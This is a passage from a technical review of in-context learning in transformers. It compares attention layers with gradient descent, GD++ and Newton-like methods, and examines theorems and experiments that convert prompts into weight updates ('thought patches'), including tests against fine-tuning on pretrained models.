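These theorems describe the best possible weights, but training might get stuck before it finds them. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that training one linear layer converges to the same preconditioned step, even though the loss is not convex. The proof assumes an unlimited supply of prompts, infinitely small training steps and starting weights below a certain size. It also assumes that the blocks of weights that would mix inputs with answers start at zero, and they stay at zero throughout training, so much of the solution's structure is present from the start. Von Oswald and colleagues' experiments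 suggest that starting from ordinary small random weights leads to the same solution, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

The theorem also shows that a longer prompt at test time can't fully make up for short prompts in training. If each training prompt has $N$ demonstrations and the test prompt has $M$, the error beyond that of the best linear predictor shrinks roughly as $1/M+1/N^2$, so part of it remains however large $M$ is. For 20 uncorrelated input variables of equal variance and $N=40$, the predictions level off at about 66% of the correct value as $M$ grows.

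### What deeper linear models learn

When von Oswald and colleagues trained models with several linear attention layers, these did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. A variant that they called GD++ described the models well. In GD++, each layer takes a gradient step and also changes the inputs stored in the tokens:

$$x_j\leftarrow(I-\gamma XX^{\top})\,x_j$$

The columns of $X$ are the demonstrations' inputs. If $XX^{\top}$ has an eigenvalue $\lambda$, the change turns it into $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$, which shrinks large eigenvalues more than small ones when $\gamma$ is small enough. With $\gamma=0.1$, eigenvalues of 4 and 1 become 1.44 and 0.81. The inputs then vary more evenly across directions, so the next gradient step makes better progress in every direction. The transformer computes this correction from the prompt instead of using a stored preconditioner.

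For two passes through the same layer, GD++ matched the trained model's predictions almost perfectly, and the weights could again be averaged without raising the loss. For five separate layers, the match required a separate step size and $\gamma$ for each layer, or ten adjustable numbers in total. Averaging the weights also raised the loss, despite the simple correction for scale that had prevented this before. The five-layer result is therefore mostly evidence about the model's predictions.

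Ahn and colleagues proved some results about these deeper models. They showed that, with Gaussian data and suitable restrictions on the weights, preconditioned gradient descent corresponds to critical points of the training loss. With looser restrictions, a generalisation of GD++ does. At a critical point the gradient is zero, so training stops changing the weights (strictly, their theorem guarantees only that the gradient can be made arbitrarily small). Such a point need not be the best one, and they showed that other critical points can exist. In their experiments, though, three-layer models with five inputs approached the predicted weights, with a loss close to zero. The matrices were near multiples of $\Sigma^{-1}$ and clearly different from those of plain gradient descent.

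### The algorithm changes with the size of the model

Akyürek and colleagues trained standard transformers, with softmax attention and MLPs, on linear functions of eight inputs. They focused especially on prompts with fewer than eight demonstrations. With so few, many weight vectors fit the demonstrations perfectly, so algorithms that agree on longer prompts can give different predictions.

A 16-layer model closely followed least squares, including its usual choice of the smallest weight vector when several fit. With noise added to the answers, the model best matched ridge regression with the optimal penalty for that amount of noise, which is also consistent with a Bayesian reading. Of the algorithms tested, one step of gradient descent best matched the one-layer models, though not very closely. Ridge regression best matched models with two to four layers, and least squares best matched those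 with eight or more.

A deep model's agreement with least squares doesn't rule out gradient descent, because a long run of gradient descent from zero also ends at the least-squares solution with the smallest weight vector. Gradient descent therefore may not be confined to the smallest models.

Akyürek and colleagues also looked for intermediate results inside a trained model by freezing it and training small networks, called probes, to recover two quantities from its activations. The probes recovered $\sum y_ix_i$ from around layer 7 and the least-squares weight vector from around layer 12. They did much worse on a control model that had learned only one fixed function. This is good evidence that the model builds a predictor in stages, but it doesn't show that the model uses gradient descent, because computing the exact solution also starts from $\sum y_ix_i$.

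### Counting layers against error

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, distinguished between the candidate algorithms by how fast they converge. They trained 12-layer transformers on Garg and colleagues' task, froze them, and fitted a new output layer to the activations at each depth. This gave a prediction after every layer, so they could compare the improvement from layer to layer with that of known algorithms from step to step.

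Their main rival to gradient descent was Newton's method for inverting a matrix. It is a second-order method, meaning that it uses the curvature of the loss (how the gradient itself changes with the weights) as well as the gradient. With $S=\sum x_ix_i^{\top}$, it improves an estimate $M_k$ of the inverse of $S$ by

$$M_{k+1}=2M_k-M_kSM_k$$

and predicts with the weights $M_k\sum y_ix_i$. The difference in speed is visible with a single input, where $S$ and $M_k$ are ordinary numbers. The remaining relative error is $1-SM_k$, and a line of algebra shows that each iteration squares it. Gradient descent multiplies the error by a constant instead. If both start at 0.5 and that constant is also 0.5, the errors run as follows.

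| Steps taken | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 0.0625 | 0.0039 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.000015 |

In Fu and colleagues' transformers, the number of Newton's method iterations that best matched each layer grew linearly with depth, by about three per layer between layers 3 and 9. The best-matching number of gradient descent steps grew exponentially, though it would have grown linearly if each layer took a fixed number of steps. Gradient descent needs 15 steps to match four Newton iterations, and that number roughly doubles with each further iteration.

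They then made the problem harder for gradient descent. Half of the directions had 100 times the variance of the other half, and the directions changed at random from prompt to prompt, so no stored preconditioner could correct for them. The transformer still matched about 21 Newton iterations, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps. They also proved that a transformer with $k+8$ layers can carry out $k$ Newton iterations. The transformer in the proof uses ReLU instead of softmax and has no causal mask.

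The evidence against one plain gradient step per layer is strong, but the evidence for Newton's method in particular is weaker. Fu and colleagues claim only that the models approximate some second-order method, because BFGS, another such method, also matched the models' progress from layer to layer. Their construction performs one iteration per layer, but the trained models seemed to perform three, so the models can't be running that construction.

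GD++ partly supports the gradient-descent view. After $K$ plain gradient steps, the remaining error along an eigenvector of $S$ is a polynomial of degree $K$ in the eigenvalue, and this low degree limits the speed. In GD++, each change to the inputs triples the degree of the eigenvalue that the next layer works with. After five layers the total can reach $1+3+9+27+81=121$, against 5 for plain gradient descent and 64 for five Newton iterations. A high degree removes this limit on speed but doesn't guarantee fast convergence. Fu and colleagues acknowledge a later finding by Vladymyrov and colleagues that a variant of gradient descent can imitate Newton's method and reach second-order rates.

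Part of the remaining disagreement is over what to call GD++, which computes a gradient in every layer but also corrects for curvature, the defining feature of a second-order method. For the comparison with fine-tuning, the label matters less than the speed of convergence. Developers fine-tune models with first-order methods, so a stack of layers that converges at a second-order rate isn't following the same steps as fine-tuning, even where both would finish with the same predictor.

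### Softmax attention and classification

Most of the exact matches come from linear attention. When von Oswald and colleagues added softmax and the normalisation used in standard transformers to their regression models, the models still resembled gradient descent, but less closely. Softmax did help when inputs and answers were in separate tokens. In that setting, a two-layer model learned to match one gradient step, apparently by using its first layer to combine each input with its answer. The researchers could train this model only with a softmax in the first layer.

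Ahn and colleagues prove a theorem about attention that replaces the softmax with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero. If the inputs have equal variance and the weights meet one restriction, a single layer can still reach its lowest error with the same pattern of weights as in the linear case, but with a different step size. The softmax is harder to analyse because each token's weight depends on the scores of all the others.

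Dragutinović and colleagues tested this idea on their classification task. For each prompt, they drew a few class vectors at random from a sphere and labelled every other point on the sphere by its nearest class vector. The model saw labelled points but not the class vectors. One setting had five classes and 100 demonstrations. For each prompt, they compared a trained layer with one gradient step, measuring the loss, the probability of the correct class and how spread out the probabilities were.

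They report that trained linear layers use the plain gradient step, while trained softmax layers use the gradient step in a kernel's feature space, with a step size that depends on the query. The softmax layer did better than the linear one on the harder versions of the task. It can tune both the width of the kernel and the overall step size, whereas the linear layer can tune only the step size. A narrow kernel gives nearby demonstrations most of the influence, which suits tasks where neighbouring points usually share a label. Their ablations indicated that the adaptive step size was also needed.

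This extends the gradient-descent description to a more realistic layer but makes it less informative. When the step size depends on where the query lies among the demonstrations, the layer behaves partly like a weighted vote of nearby demonstrations, and both descriptions fit the same formula. Zhang and Cao's normalised gradient descent is the multi-layer counterpart for two-class problems.

### Outside the training range

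A general learning algorithm should keep working when the data change. Least squares, for example, is just as accurate on noiseless data when every input is multiplied by 3 and the function stays the same.

Zhang and colleagues analysed how their trained linear layer handles prompts that differ from its training data. It handles new functions well, and when these are noisy or nonlinear, it approaches the best linear predictor as prompts get longer. It also handles unusual queries if there are enough demonstrations. However, it makes errors when the inputs change. If every input is multiplied by $c$, the prediction for a long prompt is $c^2$ times the correct answer, so tripling the inputs makes it nine times too large. This failure is consistent with gradient descent, because a step of fixed size overshoots in the same way when the loss becomes steeper.

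Training a single linear layer on more varied inputs doesn't make its predictions accurate, because the layer still has only one stored preconditioner. When the variance of each input was drawn anew for each prompt from an exponential distribution, the layer's average prediction approached only a third of the correct value.

Larger models are more robust, but they fail too. With 40 demonstrations, Garg and colleagues' 12-layer model had an error of 0.0006 at the original input scale, 0.043 when they doubled the inputs and 0.58 when they tripled them. Tripling the function's weights instead raised the error only to 0.028. When the inputs varied much less in some directions than in others, the model did about as well as least squares for the first ten demonstrations and then stopped improving. The result was more favourable with noisy demonstrations, where the error of least squares peaks when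 the number of demonstrations is close to the number of input dimensions. The model's error showed the same peak, although it had never seen noise in training.

Zhang and colleagues trained similar models on prompts with different input variances. This helped, but at the largest scale they tested, the models still did worse than least squares. Errors also jumped when a prompt held more demonstrations than any in training. Zhang and colleagues suspect the position codes, because those for later positions were untrained and still random.

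These larger models learned procedures that work well near their training data, but none learned a fully general form of regression. Any match with a textbook algorithm is known to hold only in the range where someone has tested it. The table lists the main results, and "expressible" means that the result was proved by constructing the weights by hand.

| Architecture | Task | Algorithm | Proved or measured |
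|---|---|---|---|
| One linear attention layer | Linear regression, inputs of equal variance | One gradient step | Proved optimal (Mahankali and colleagues); measured in trained layers (von Oswald and colleagues) |
| One linear attention layer | Linear regression, inputs of unequal variance | One preconditioned gradient step | Proved optimal (Ahn and colleagues); training proved to reach it from suitable starting weights (Zhang and colleagues) |
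| One linear attention layer | Nonlinear functions with certain symmetries | One gradient step on a linear regression | Proved optimal (Mahankali and colleagues) |
| Two to five linear attention layers | Linear regression | GD++ | Measured (von Oswald and colleagues); a generalised form proved to correspond to critical points (Ahn and colleagues) |
| Standard transformers, 1 to 16 layers | Linear regression, 8 inputs | Closest to one gradient step, then ridge regression, then least squares as depth grows | Measured (Akyürek and colleagues) |
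| Standard transformer, 12 layers | Linear regression, 20 inputs | A second-order method similar to Newton's | Measured; Newton's method proved expressible with ReLU attention (Fu and colleagues) |
| One softmax attention layer | Classification of points on a sphere | One kernel gradient step with an adaptive step size | Proved expressible; measured in trained layers (Dragutinović and colleagues) |
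| Several softmax attention layers | Logistic regression | Normalised gradient descent | Proved expressible (Zhang and Cao) |

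## Can any prompt be rewritten as a change in the weights?

Most of the results so far depend on the form of attention, the layout of the prompt or the training tasks. Dherin and colleagues proved one that depends on none of these. It starts from the fact that a context can reach the MLP only through the vector that attention passes on. Let $A(x)$ be that vector for the query token $x$ on its own, and let $A(C,x)$ be the vector for the same token when the context $C$ comes before it. The MLP begins by multiplying this vector by a matrix $W$. The theorem gives a change to $W$ that makes up exactly for the missing context:

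$$(W+\Delta W)\,A(x)=W\,A(C,x),\qquad \Delta W=\frac{W\,\big(A(C,x)-A(x)\big)\,A(x)^{\top}}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^2}$$

We can check the formula by multiplying $\Delta W$ by $A(x)$. Since $A(x)^{\top}A(x)$ equals $\lVert A(x)\rVert^2$, it cancels the denominator and leaves $W(A(C,x)-A(x))$. Adding this to $WA(x)$ gives $WA(C,x)$, so the rest of the MLP receives the same input as it would with the context and produces the same output. The formula requires only that $A(x)$ is not zero.

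Suppose $W$ is the two-by-two identity matrix, $A(x)=(1,0)$ and $A(C,x)=(1,1)$. The context adds $(0,1)$ to the attention output, and the update is

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The changed matrix $W+\Delta W$ turns $(1,0)$ into $(1,1)$, just as the context did. Any numbers in the second column of $\Delta W$ would have worked for this query, because multiplying by $(1,0)$ uses only the first column. The theorem uses the change with the smallest sum of squared entries, which has zeros in that second column. The changed matrix therefore gives the same output as $W$ for vectors orthogonal to $A(x)$, such as $(0,1)$.

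The update is one column vector times one row vector, so it has rank one however many demonstrations the context holds. A gradient step on $N$ demonstrations, by contrast, is a sum of up to $N$ such products. Dherin and colleagues point out that ROME, a method for editing facts stored in a language model, also makes rank-one changes to MLP matrices, and they suggest that such matrices may be central to how models organise information. A simpler explanation for the low rank is that a rank-one change is always enough to map a single vector to a new output.

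Computing the update requires running the model on the full prompt first, because the formula contains $A(C,x)$. The theorem can therefore describe a prompt's effect only after the fact. It also applies to part of a context, so one could absorb the demonstrations into the weights and leave an instruction in the prompt.

### From one block to a real model

The formula above leaves out the skip connection, which adds the MLP's input to its output. Changing $W$ corrects the MLP's output, but the input added to it still lacks the context. Dherin and colleagues correct this by also adding $A(C,x)-A(x)$ to the bias, a fixed vector that the MLP adds to its output. The transformer block's output then exactly matches what the original model produces with the context, so the same two changes work in the next block, and so on through the whole model.

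They checked this on a 10-layer transformer with softmax attention, trained on linear regression with two inputs. They ran it once with the context and once with the changed weights in place of the context. Across 100 test tasks, the outputs of the blocks agreed to about one part in a million, which is roughly the error expected from rounding.

Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, pointed out that an earlier version of the skip-connection result did not match standard blocks, because it left the original activation out of the MLP's input. They gave a corrected version that includes layer normalisation (a rescaling of the activation before attention and before the MLP) and applies to any block and any token position. If $f$ is the full input to the MLP without the context and $g$ the full input with it, the update is

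$$\Delta W=\frac{W(g-f)f^{\top}}{\lVert f\rVert^2}$$

The tests used only five-layer models trained on regression. The formula works for any vector $g$ and any nonzero vector $f$, even if the two are unrelated. For example, the changed block can reproduce the original block's output for any other token in the prompt while receiving only the query, because the update includes the difference between that token and the query.

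Unlike this design, many current language models use gated MLPs, which multiply the input by two matrices and combine the results, and many have no biases. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026) gave each of the two input matrices its own rank-one update. In models like Llama and Falcon, the skip-connection correction can go into the MLP's last matrix, instead of a bias, as another rank-one update. In Google's Gemma, a normalisation step follows that matrix, so they changed that step's vector of scale factors instead. This requires dividing by each entry of the MLP's normalised output, which is risky when some entries are close to zero.

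Their general theorem has two conditions. A change to the parameters must be able to compensate for any change in the MLP's input, and to add any vector to the MLP's output. They proved that most common designs meet both conditions, including mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many MLPs. A block fails if it ends with a normalisation step whose scale factors can't change, because this limits the size of the block's output, and the effect of the context may be larger than that limit. They know of no real architecture like this.

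The proofs cover Llama, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-2, but Goldwaser and colleagues tested Gemma 3, with 1 billion and 4 billion weights, and Falcon, with 7 billion. The text prompts were short instructions, such as a request for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. For every token of the answer, they computed a new set of updates that absorbed the prompt and all the text generated so far. With 32-bit numbers, the changed models always chose the same next token as the originals. With the less precise 16-bit numbers often used in practice, Gemma's choices matched the original's 87.5% of the time, or 100% with a variant of the update that mostly avoids the risky division. Falcon's choices matched every time without that variant.

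These tests confirm that the algebra holds in real models at realistic precision. They provide little evidence about in-context learning, since none of the prompts was a list of demonstrations. They also don't show where in the model any learning happens. Goldwaser and colleagues note that infinitely many weight updates would give the same output, and that in theory changing the last layer alone could reproduce the effect of the whole context. They spread the change over all the layers partly because this keeps it small and numerically stable.

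### Is the weight change a gradient step?

Dherin and colleagues also describe the updates as a form of gradient descent. They add the context one token at a time and compute the implicit update after each addition, which gives a sequence of matrices $W_0, W_1, \dots, W_n$. The difference between neighbouring matrices depends on how much the new token changed the attention output, so a token that doesn't affect that output causes no change. They prove that each difference equals one gradient step, with learning rate $1/\lVert A(x)\rVert^2$, on a loss that is linear in $W$.

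Their own Remark 2.7 explains why this adds little. Take any sequence in which each matrix is the previous one plus some change $G_i$. For any learning rate $h$, the same change is a gradient step on the loss

$$L_i(W)=-\frac{1}{h}\,\mathrm{trace}(G_i^{\top}W)$$

because the gradient of this loss is $-G_i/h$. In the two-by-two example, a learning rate of 1 gives a loss equal to minus the lower left entry of $W$. A gradient step raises that entry by 1, which is the required update, but, as in Dai and colleagues' reading of linear attention, the loss has no minimum and refers to no task. If someone picked the changes $G_i$ by rolling dice, they would still be gradient steps in this sense.

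The loss also changes with every token, and one can write it down only after measuring that token's effect. Dherin and colleagues also break the same prompt into steps a second way, absorbing tokens from the front of the context while the later ones stay in place. This method produces the same output through different intermediate matrices and generally ends at a different final matrix. If reading a prompt were a training run, there would be one sequence of weights, but the theorem allows several and gives no reason except convenience to prefer one.

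The theorem requires neither demonstrations nor trained weights, so the identity holds for a shopping list as well as for a list of harmful demonstrations. Goldwaser and colleagues describe the updates as "not merely algebraic rearrangements" because the updates can be written as gradient steps. But the loss they construct is also linear in the weights, so Remark 2.7 applies to it. They acknowledge in their discussion of limitations that the equivalence does not imply that a transformer runs this learning algorithm.

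Any claim that the updates amount to learning therefore needs separate evidence that they reduce the error on a real task. One of two pieces of evidence from Dherin and colleagues is another existence proof, much like von Oswald and colleagues' construction. It shows that with linear attention and suitable hand-chosen weights, the implicit update becomes a least-squares gradient step.

The other is an experiment with softmax attention. They took a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression with two inputs and gave it a growing number of demonstrations of a new function. After each one, they computed the implicit update for a test query. They also fine-tuned the same MLP matrix with SGD on the same demonstrations, one at a time, with a learning rate tuned for the task. The two methods reduced the test loss similarly, and the implicit updates pointed in nearly the same direction as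 the SGD gradients.

This result goes beyond the theorem, which allows the directions to differ. The evidence is still narrow, because the model had only one layer and was trained for exactly this kind of prompt, and both methods had to move the same matrix towards the same answers. A useful control would be to repeat the comparison with an untrained model, where the implicit updates still exist but there is no reason to expect them to align with those of SGD.

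A further experiment shows that the usefulness of the updates depends on the layer that produces them. Dherin and colleagues replaced attention with a recurrent network, which reads tokens one at a time into a fixed-size memory. The theorem still holds. As the context grew, the changes between successive implicit updates shrank towards zero with attention but stayed erratic with the recurrent network. Dherin and colleagues think this explains why recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning. However, softmax attention averages over the tokens in the context, so each new token tends to change the result only a little when the context is long, whether or not the model is learning anything.

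### Why a single prompt needs many updates

Fine-tuning produces one set of weights that is used for every later query. The implicit update is different for each query, because its formula contains both $A(x)$ and $A(C,x)$. In the two-by-two example, suppose a second query has $A(x)=(2,0)$ and the context again adds $(0,1)$. The correct result is $(2,1)$, but the update computed for the first query gives $(2,2)$. The lower left entry of $\Delta W$ must be 1 for the first query and 0.5 for the second, so no single $\Delta W$ is right for both.

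Adding a fixed vector $(0,1)$ to the output would solve this case. But in general, a fixed matrix and a fixed vector together can represent the context's effect only if that effect is a linear function of $A(x)$ plus a constant. Softmax attention doesn't guarantee this, because the context's contribution depends nonlinearly on how well the query vector matches each earlier token. Each new token in a generated answer is also a new query, so a 100-token answer needs 100 sets of updates, each covering every layer.

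Linear attention comes closer to allowing a permanent change. There, the context adds the matrix $\sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}$ times the query vector to the attention output. This matrix depends only on the context, because the causal mask prevents earlier tokens from reflecting the query. A model that could store the matrix and apply it to each new query vector would no longer need the context. Dherin and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Exact conversion of in-context learning to model weights in linearized-attention transformers* by adding bias terms to the attention layers to hold the information. They also report that Chen and colleagues proved exact conversion is impossible in the standard architecture, which lacks these terms.

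Dherin and colleagues present their theorem as a counterpoint to this impossibility result, arguing that the MLP can absorb what the attention weights can't. But their theorem allows a different weight change for each query, while Chen and colleagues wanted one change that works for every query. Even with linear attention, the MLP update contains the fixed matrix multiplied by a factor that depends on the query.

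Two queries after the same demonstrations correspond to two different fine-tuned models, which weakens the analogy with fine-tuning. The theorem doesn't establish how similar those models are. If the updates were nearly the same for all relevant queries, one fixed weight change would approximate the prompt well. Several groups have tested this by replacing a prompt with such a change and measuring what is lost.

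### Approximating a prompt with one fixed change

Dherin and colleagues call their fixed change a "thought patch". They compute the exact updates for a set of calibration queries, then use least squares to find the single matrix that best reproduces the effects of all these updates. They tested this on a one-layer regression model with between 1 and 100 calibration queries. With few queries, the patch worked well only on those queries. As the number grew, its error on 100 new queries fell towards its error on the calibration queries, and the patched model's output approached that of the model with the full context.

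Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, extended this method to a language model, Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights. They run the model on a few examples (often ten) with the prompt and again without it. If $\delta_i$ is the shift that the prompt causes in the attention output at token $i$, and $a_i$ is the attention output without the prompt, their patch consists of

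$$\delta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i,\qquad \Delta=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}W\delta_i a_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_ia_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

The vector $\delta$ is the average shift. It has the same form as a steering vector, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Mazzawi and colleagues see their derivation as justifying the practice of computing steering vectors by averaging. The matrix $\Delta$ is the least-squares solution and usually has a rank higher than one, because it is fitted to many tokens. Mazzawi and colleagues apply the changes layer by layer, rerunning the changed model as they go.

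In *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples*, Woo, Shin and Hwang (2026) change the attention layer's output matrix instead of the MLP. They measure the shift that a fixed set of demonstrations causes in the attention output, and fit a linear function plus a constant that predicts this shift from what the attention heads compute without the demonstrations. The calibration examples, 25 per class in the classification tests, include the correct answers. After they merge the fitted change into the weights, the model needs no demonstrations.

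Also in November 2026, *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) used other AI models to write the change in the weights. Four leading models, which the paper calls editors, had access to the weights of the 494-million-parameter Qwen2.5 and to 16 examples of a task, such as finding antonyms or translating words into French. The editors could run Qwen2.5 at most 50 times, could not compute gradients, and were not told about in-context learning.

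Skianis and Likas classified the strategies used in 138 runs. In 89 of them, the editors mainly injected a task vector, which is the shift that the examples cause in the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. In the sparsest updates, they stored this vector in a few units of an MLP. An MLP unit has input weights that determine when it becomes active and output weights that determine what it then adds to the activation. The editors set the input weights to respond to the end of a prompt in the test format, and the output weights to add the task vector. Claude Fable 5.1's edits typically changed only 8,512 of the 494 million weights.

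Fixed weight changes can also supplement a stored context instead of replacing it. *PatchKV* (2026) uses them alongside a compressed KV cache, the store of key and value vectors that a model keeps for earlier tokens. Following Mazzawi and colleagues' least-squares approach, it fits an update to the MLPs on a set of reference queries and merges that update into the model.

### How well the fixed changes work

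The table compares each fixed change with the prompt it was meant to replace. For the original wording, it shows each of the four AI editors' average result over the runs that editor finished.

| Fixed change | Model | Test | Score with the prompt (%) | Score with the fixed change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought patch (Mazzawi and colleagues) | Gemma 3 1B | Adding or multiplying three digits | 100 | 100 |
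| | | French words into English | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| | | Capitals of countries | 79.0 | 47.6 |
| | | Looking up entries in a made-up 32-entry dictionary | 100 | 91 |
| | | The same dictionary, with reworded questions | not reported | 42.7 |
| Thought patch (tested by Woo and colleagues) | Llama 3.2 3B | 12 classification tasks | 78.6 | 70.8 |
| | Gemma 2 27B | 12 classification tasks | 87.9 | 84.7 |
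| | Qwen3.5 0.8B | 12 classification tasks | 68.5 | 56.2 |
| Attention patch (Woo and colleagues) | Llama 3.2 3B | 12 classification tasks | 78.6 | 80.7 |
| | Gemma 2 27B | 12 classification tasks | 87.9 | 87.3 |
| | Qwen3.5 0.8B | 12 classification tasks | 68.5 | 70.4 |
| AI editors (Skianis and Likas) | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Six word and number tasks, original wording | 89.3 | 88.5 to 93.0 |
| | | The same tasks, question-and-answer wording (Fable 5.1) | 89 | 13 |

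Mazzawi and colleagues' best results come from easy cases. In the arithmetic tests, the prompt was only an instruction to add or multiply, and the reported score is the best of ten successive patches on 20 test problems. They also used a patch to replace an instruction to rewrite toxic sentences politely. The patched model's output was toxic about as often as with the instruction (6.2% against 6.7%), but it preserved the meaning less well (a similarity score of 62 against 68). The translation scores also measure similarity of meaning, not exact answers. The patch did worst where each query has its own answer, as with capital cities. An instruction to give the capital specifies which of the model's many stored facts to retrieve, and a linear correction fitted to a handful of countries apparently doesn't do this reliably for others.

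Woo and colleagues tested thought patches using demonstrations. The patched Llama and Qwen models did worse than the unchanged models, which scored 73.5% and 61.0% without any demonstrations. On one set of multiple-choice science questions, Llama answered 87% correctly without demonstrations or the patch, but only 46% with the patch.

Their own attention patches did much better, mainly because they changed the matrices. For Llama, a patch that only added a fixed vector in each layer averaged 72.8%, slightly below the model with no demonstrations. A patch that only changed the matrices averaged 80.6%, almost as high as the full patch. The effect of the demonstrations in these tasks therefore varies with the query, as the formula for the implicit update implies. But much of the useful variation is close to linear in what the attention heads compute without the demonstrations.

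For simpler tasks, a fixed vector can be enough. Skianis and Likas wrote a script that stored a task vector in a single MLP unit, without an AI editor. The vector reached 82% to 90% on antonyms, capitals and past tenses, but 38% on French and almost nothing on the two arithmetic tasks. The AI editors did well on all six by changing strategy when the vector failed. Skianis and Likas also tested a fixed rank-one update based on Dherin and colleagues' formula. This update averaged 13%, but they tuned only its layer and size, and they caution that a better implementation might score higher. A low score is still to be expected, because the update was designed for one query and applied to many.

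Some of the editors' success came from prior knowledge of the tasks. In about half of the runs, the editors used additional examples they had written. When Skianis and Likas allowed only the 16 supplied examples, the three editors they tested reached between 79.5% and 85.8%. Counting unfinished runs also lowers some averages in the standard test, most of all for Claude Opus 5.5, whose average falls from 90.4% to 80.5%.

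How well a fixed change works also depends heavily on the wording of the query. The drop from 91% to 42.7% in the dictionary test came only from asking for the same entries in different words. Fable 5.1's edits failed under a new wording because the units it wrote respond to the format of the original prompt. Skianis and Likas showed GPT-6 Astra four wordings and told it that they would average its score over them. Its average on those four then rose from 32% to 78%, but it scored only 21% on five other wordings.

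Models fine-tuned on the same 16 examples scored between 17% and 30% on those five, a range that includes GPT-6 Astra's score, while the model with demonstrations in its prompt scored 80%. The comparison somewhat favours the prompt, because its demonstrations used the same new wording as the queries. But the gap also reflects a real difference between the methods. The model computes the effect of demonstrations in its prompt separately for each query, whereas a fixed change to the weights has to be made before the queries are known.

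A fixed change to the weights is attractive because it saves computation. Woo and colleagues estimate that, on grade-school mathematics problems, Llama needs about 269 times as much computation per query with 16,000 tokens of demonstrations as with none. The patched model needs no more than the original does without demonstrations. Llama scored 70.3% on these problems with either the patch or the demonstrations, averaged over prompts of 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. Gemma 2 did worse with the patch, scoring 82% to 84%, compared with about 88% for prompts of up to 4,000 tokens.

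A patched model can match the average accuracy of a model given demonstrations and still behave differently on individual tasks. In one of Woo and colleagues' tasks, the model has to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Demonstrations lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.9% to 50.7%, but the patched model scored 68.7%. The patch may have avoided the drop because its calibration used correct answers. Across tasks, the gains from patches and from demonstrations were still strongly correlated.

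Skianis and Likas also compared individual answers. The edited models gave the same output as the model with demonstrations on 83% to 85% of test items, but most of these were items both got right. When the model with demonstrations was wrong, the edited models gave the same wrong answer only 12% to 20% of the time, and models fine-tuned on the same examples did so 13% to 18% of the time.

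## Do pretrained language models respond to examples as they do to fine-tuning?

Thought patches and similar weight changes are fitted to the effects of a prompt, so their success doesn't show that fine-tuning on the same demonstrations would change the model in the same way. Dai and colleagues directly compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same demonstrations, using two GPT models with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion weights and six classification tasks. The models had to identify the sentiment of a film review (SST2, SST5 and MR), whether a sentence is subjective (Subj), the topic of a news article (AGNews), and whether one statement follows from another (CB).

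The researchers gave each model up to 32 demonstrations in its prompt and trained a copy on the same examples with one pass of SGD, changing only the key and value matrices. For each task, they tried seven random sets of demonstrations and kept the one that worked best in the prompt. They also tried 36 learning rates and kept the best one for fine-tuning. On SST5, none of the 36 improved the smaller model, so they searched more finely until they found one that did. The chosen rates ranged from 0.00016 to 0.2.

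The table gives the accuracy of each model in per cent.

| Task | 1.3B, neither | 1.3B, fine-tuned | 1.3B, demonstrations | 2.7B, neither | 2.7B, fine-tuned | 2.7B, demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 70.5 | 73.9 | 92.7 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 95.0 |
| SST5 | 39.3 | 39.5 | 45.0 | 35.9 | 39.1 | 46.5 |
| MR | 65.9 | 73.0 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 80.0 | 91.3 |
| Subj | 72.6 | 77.8 | 90.0 | 75.2 | 86.1 | 90.3 |
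| AGNews | 46.3 | 65.3 | 79.2 | 39.8 | 65.7 | 80.3 |
| CB | 37.5 | 55.4 | 57.1 | 42.9 | 57.1 | 55.4 |

Demonstrations produced higher accuracy than fine-tuning in 11 of the 12 comparisons. On SST2, they raised the smaller model's accuracy by 22 percentage points, while fine-tuning raised it by about 3. Equivalent methods would produce the same accuracy, so these results rule out exact equivalence for this recipe. The case for the strong correspondence therefore depends on whether the two methods at least change the model in similar ways.

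### Four measures of similarity

Dai and colleagues used four measures, two of which are based on the cosine between vectors. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

| Measure | What it compares | 1.3B | 2.7B | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Of the queries that fine-tuning corrected, the share that demonstrations also corrected | 85.6% | 89.4% | none |
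| Attention output | Cosine between the changes that the two methods make to each layer's attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 | about 0 for random changes |
| Attention map | Cosine between the two methods' attention scores for the query's own tokens | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 for the model before fine-tuning |
| Attention to examples | Rank correlation between the two methods' attention to the example tokens | 0.193 | 0.214 | about 0 for random weights |

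The high recall score partly reflects the model's accuracy with demonstrations. On SST2, the smaller model's recall was 91.8%, slightly below its overall accuracy of 92.7%. With demonstrations, the model was therefore no more likely to answer correctly on the queries that fine-tuning had corrected than on the rest. Recall also excludes every query that demonstrations corrected and fine-tuning did not, and on SST2 these account for most of the improvement from demonstrations.

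A fine-tuned model has no training examples in its prompt to attend to, so for the last measure the researchers used the dual form to define an equivalent of attention to the examples. They recorded the query vectors of the example tokens during training, then took the dot product of each with the query vector of the token that produces the answer. A rank correlation of 0.193 means that the two methods put about 60% of pairs of example tokens in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

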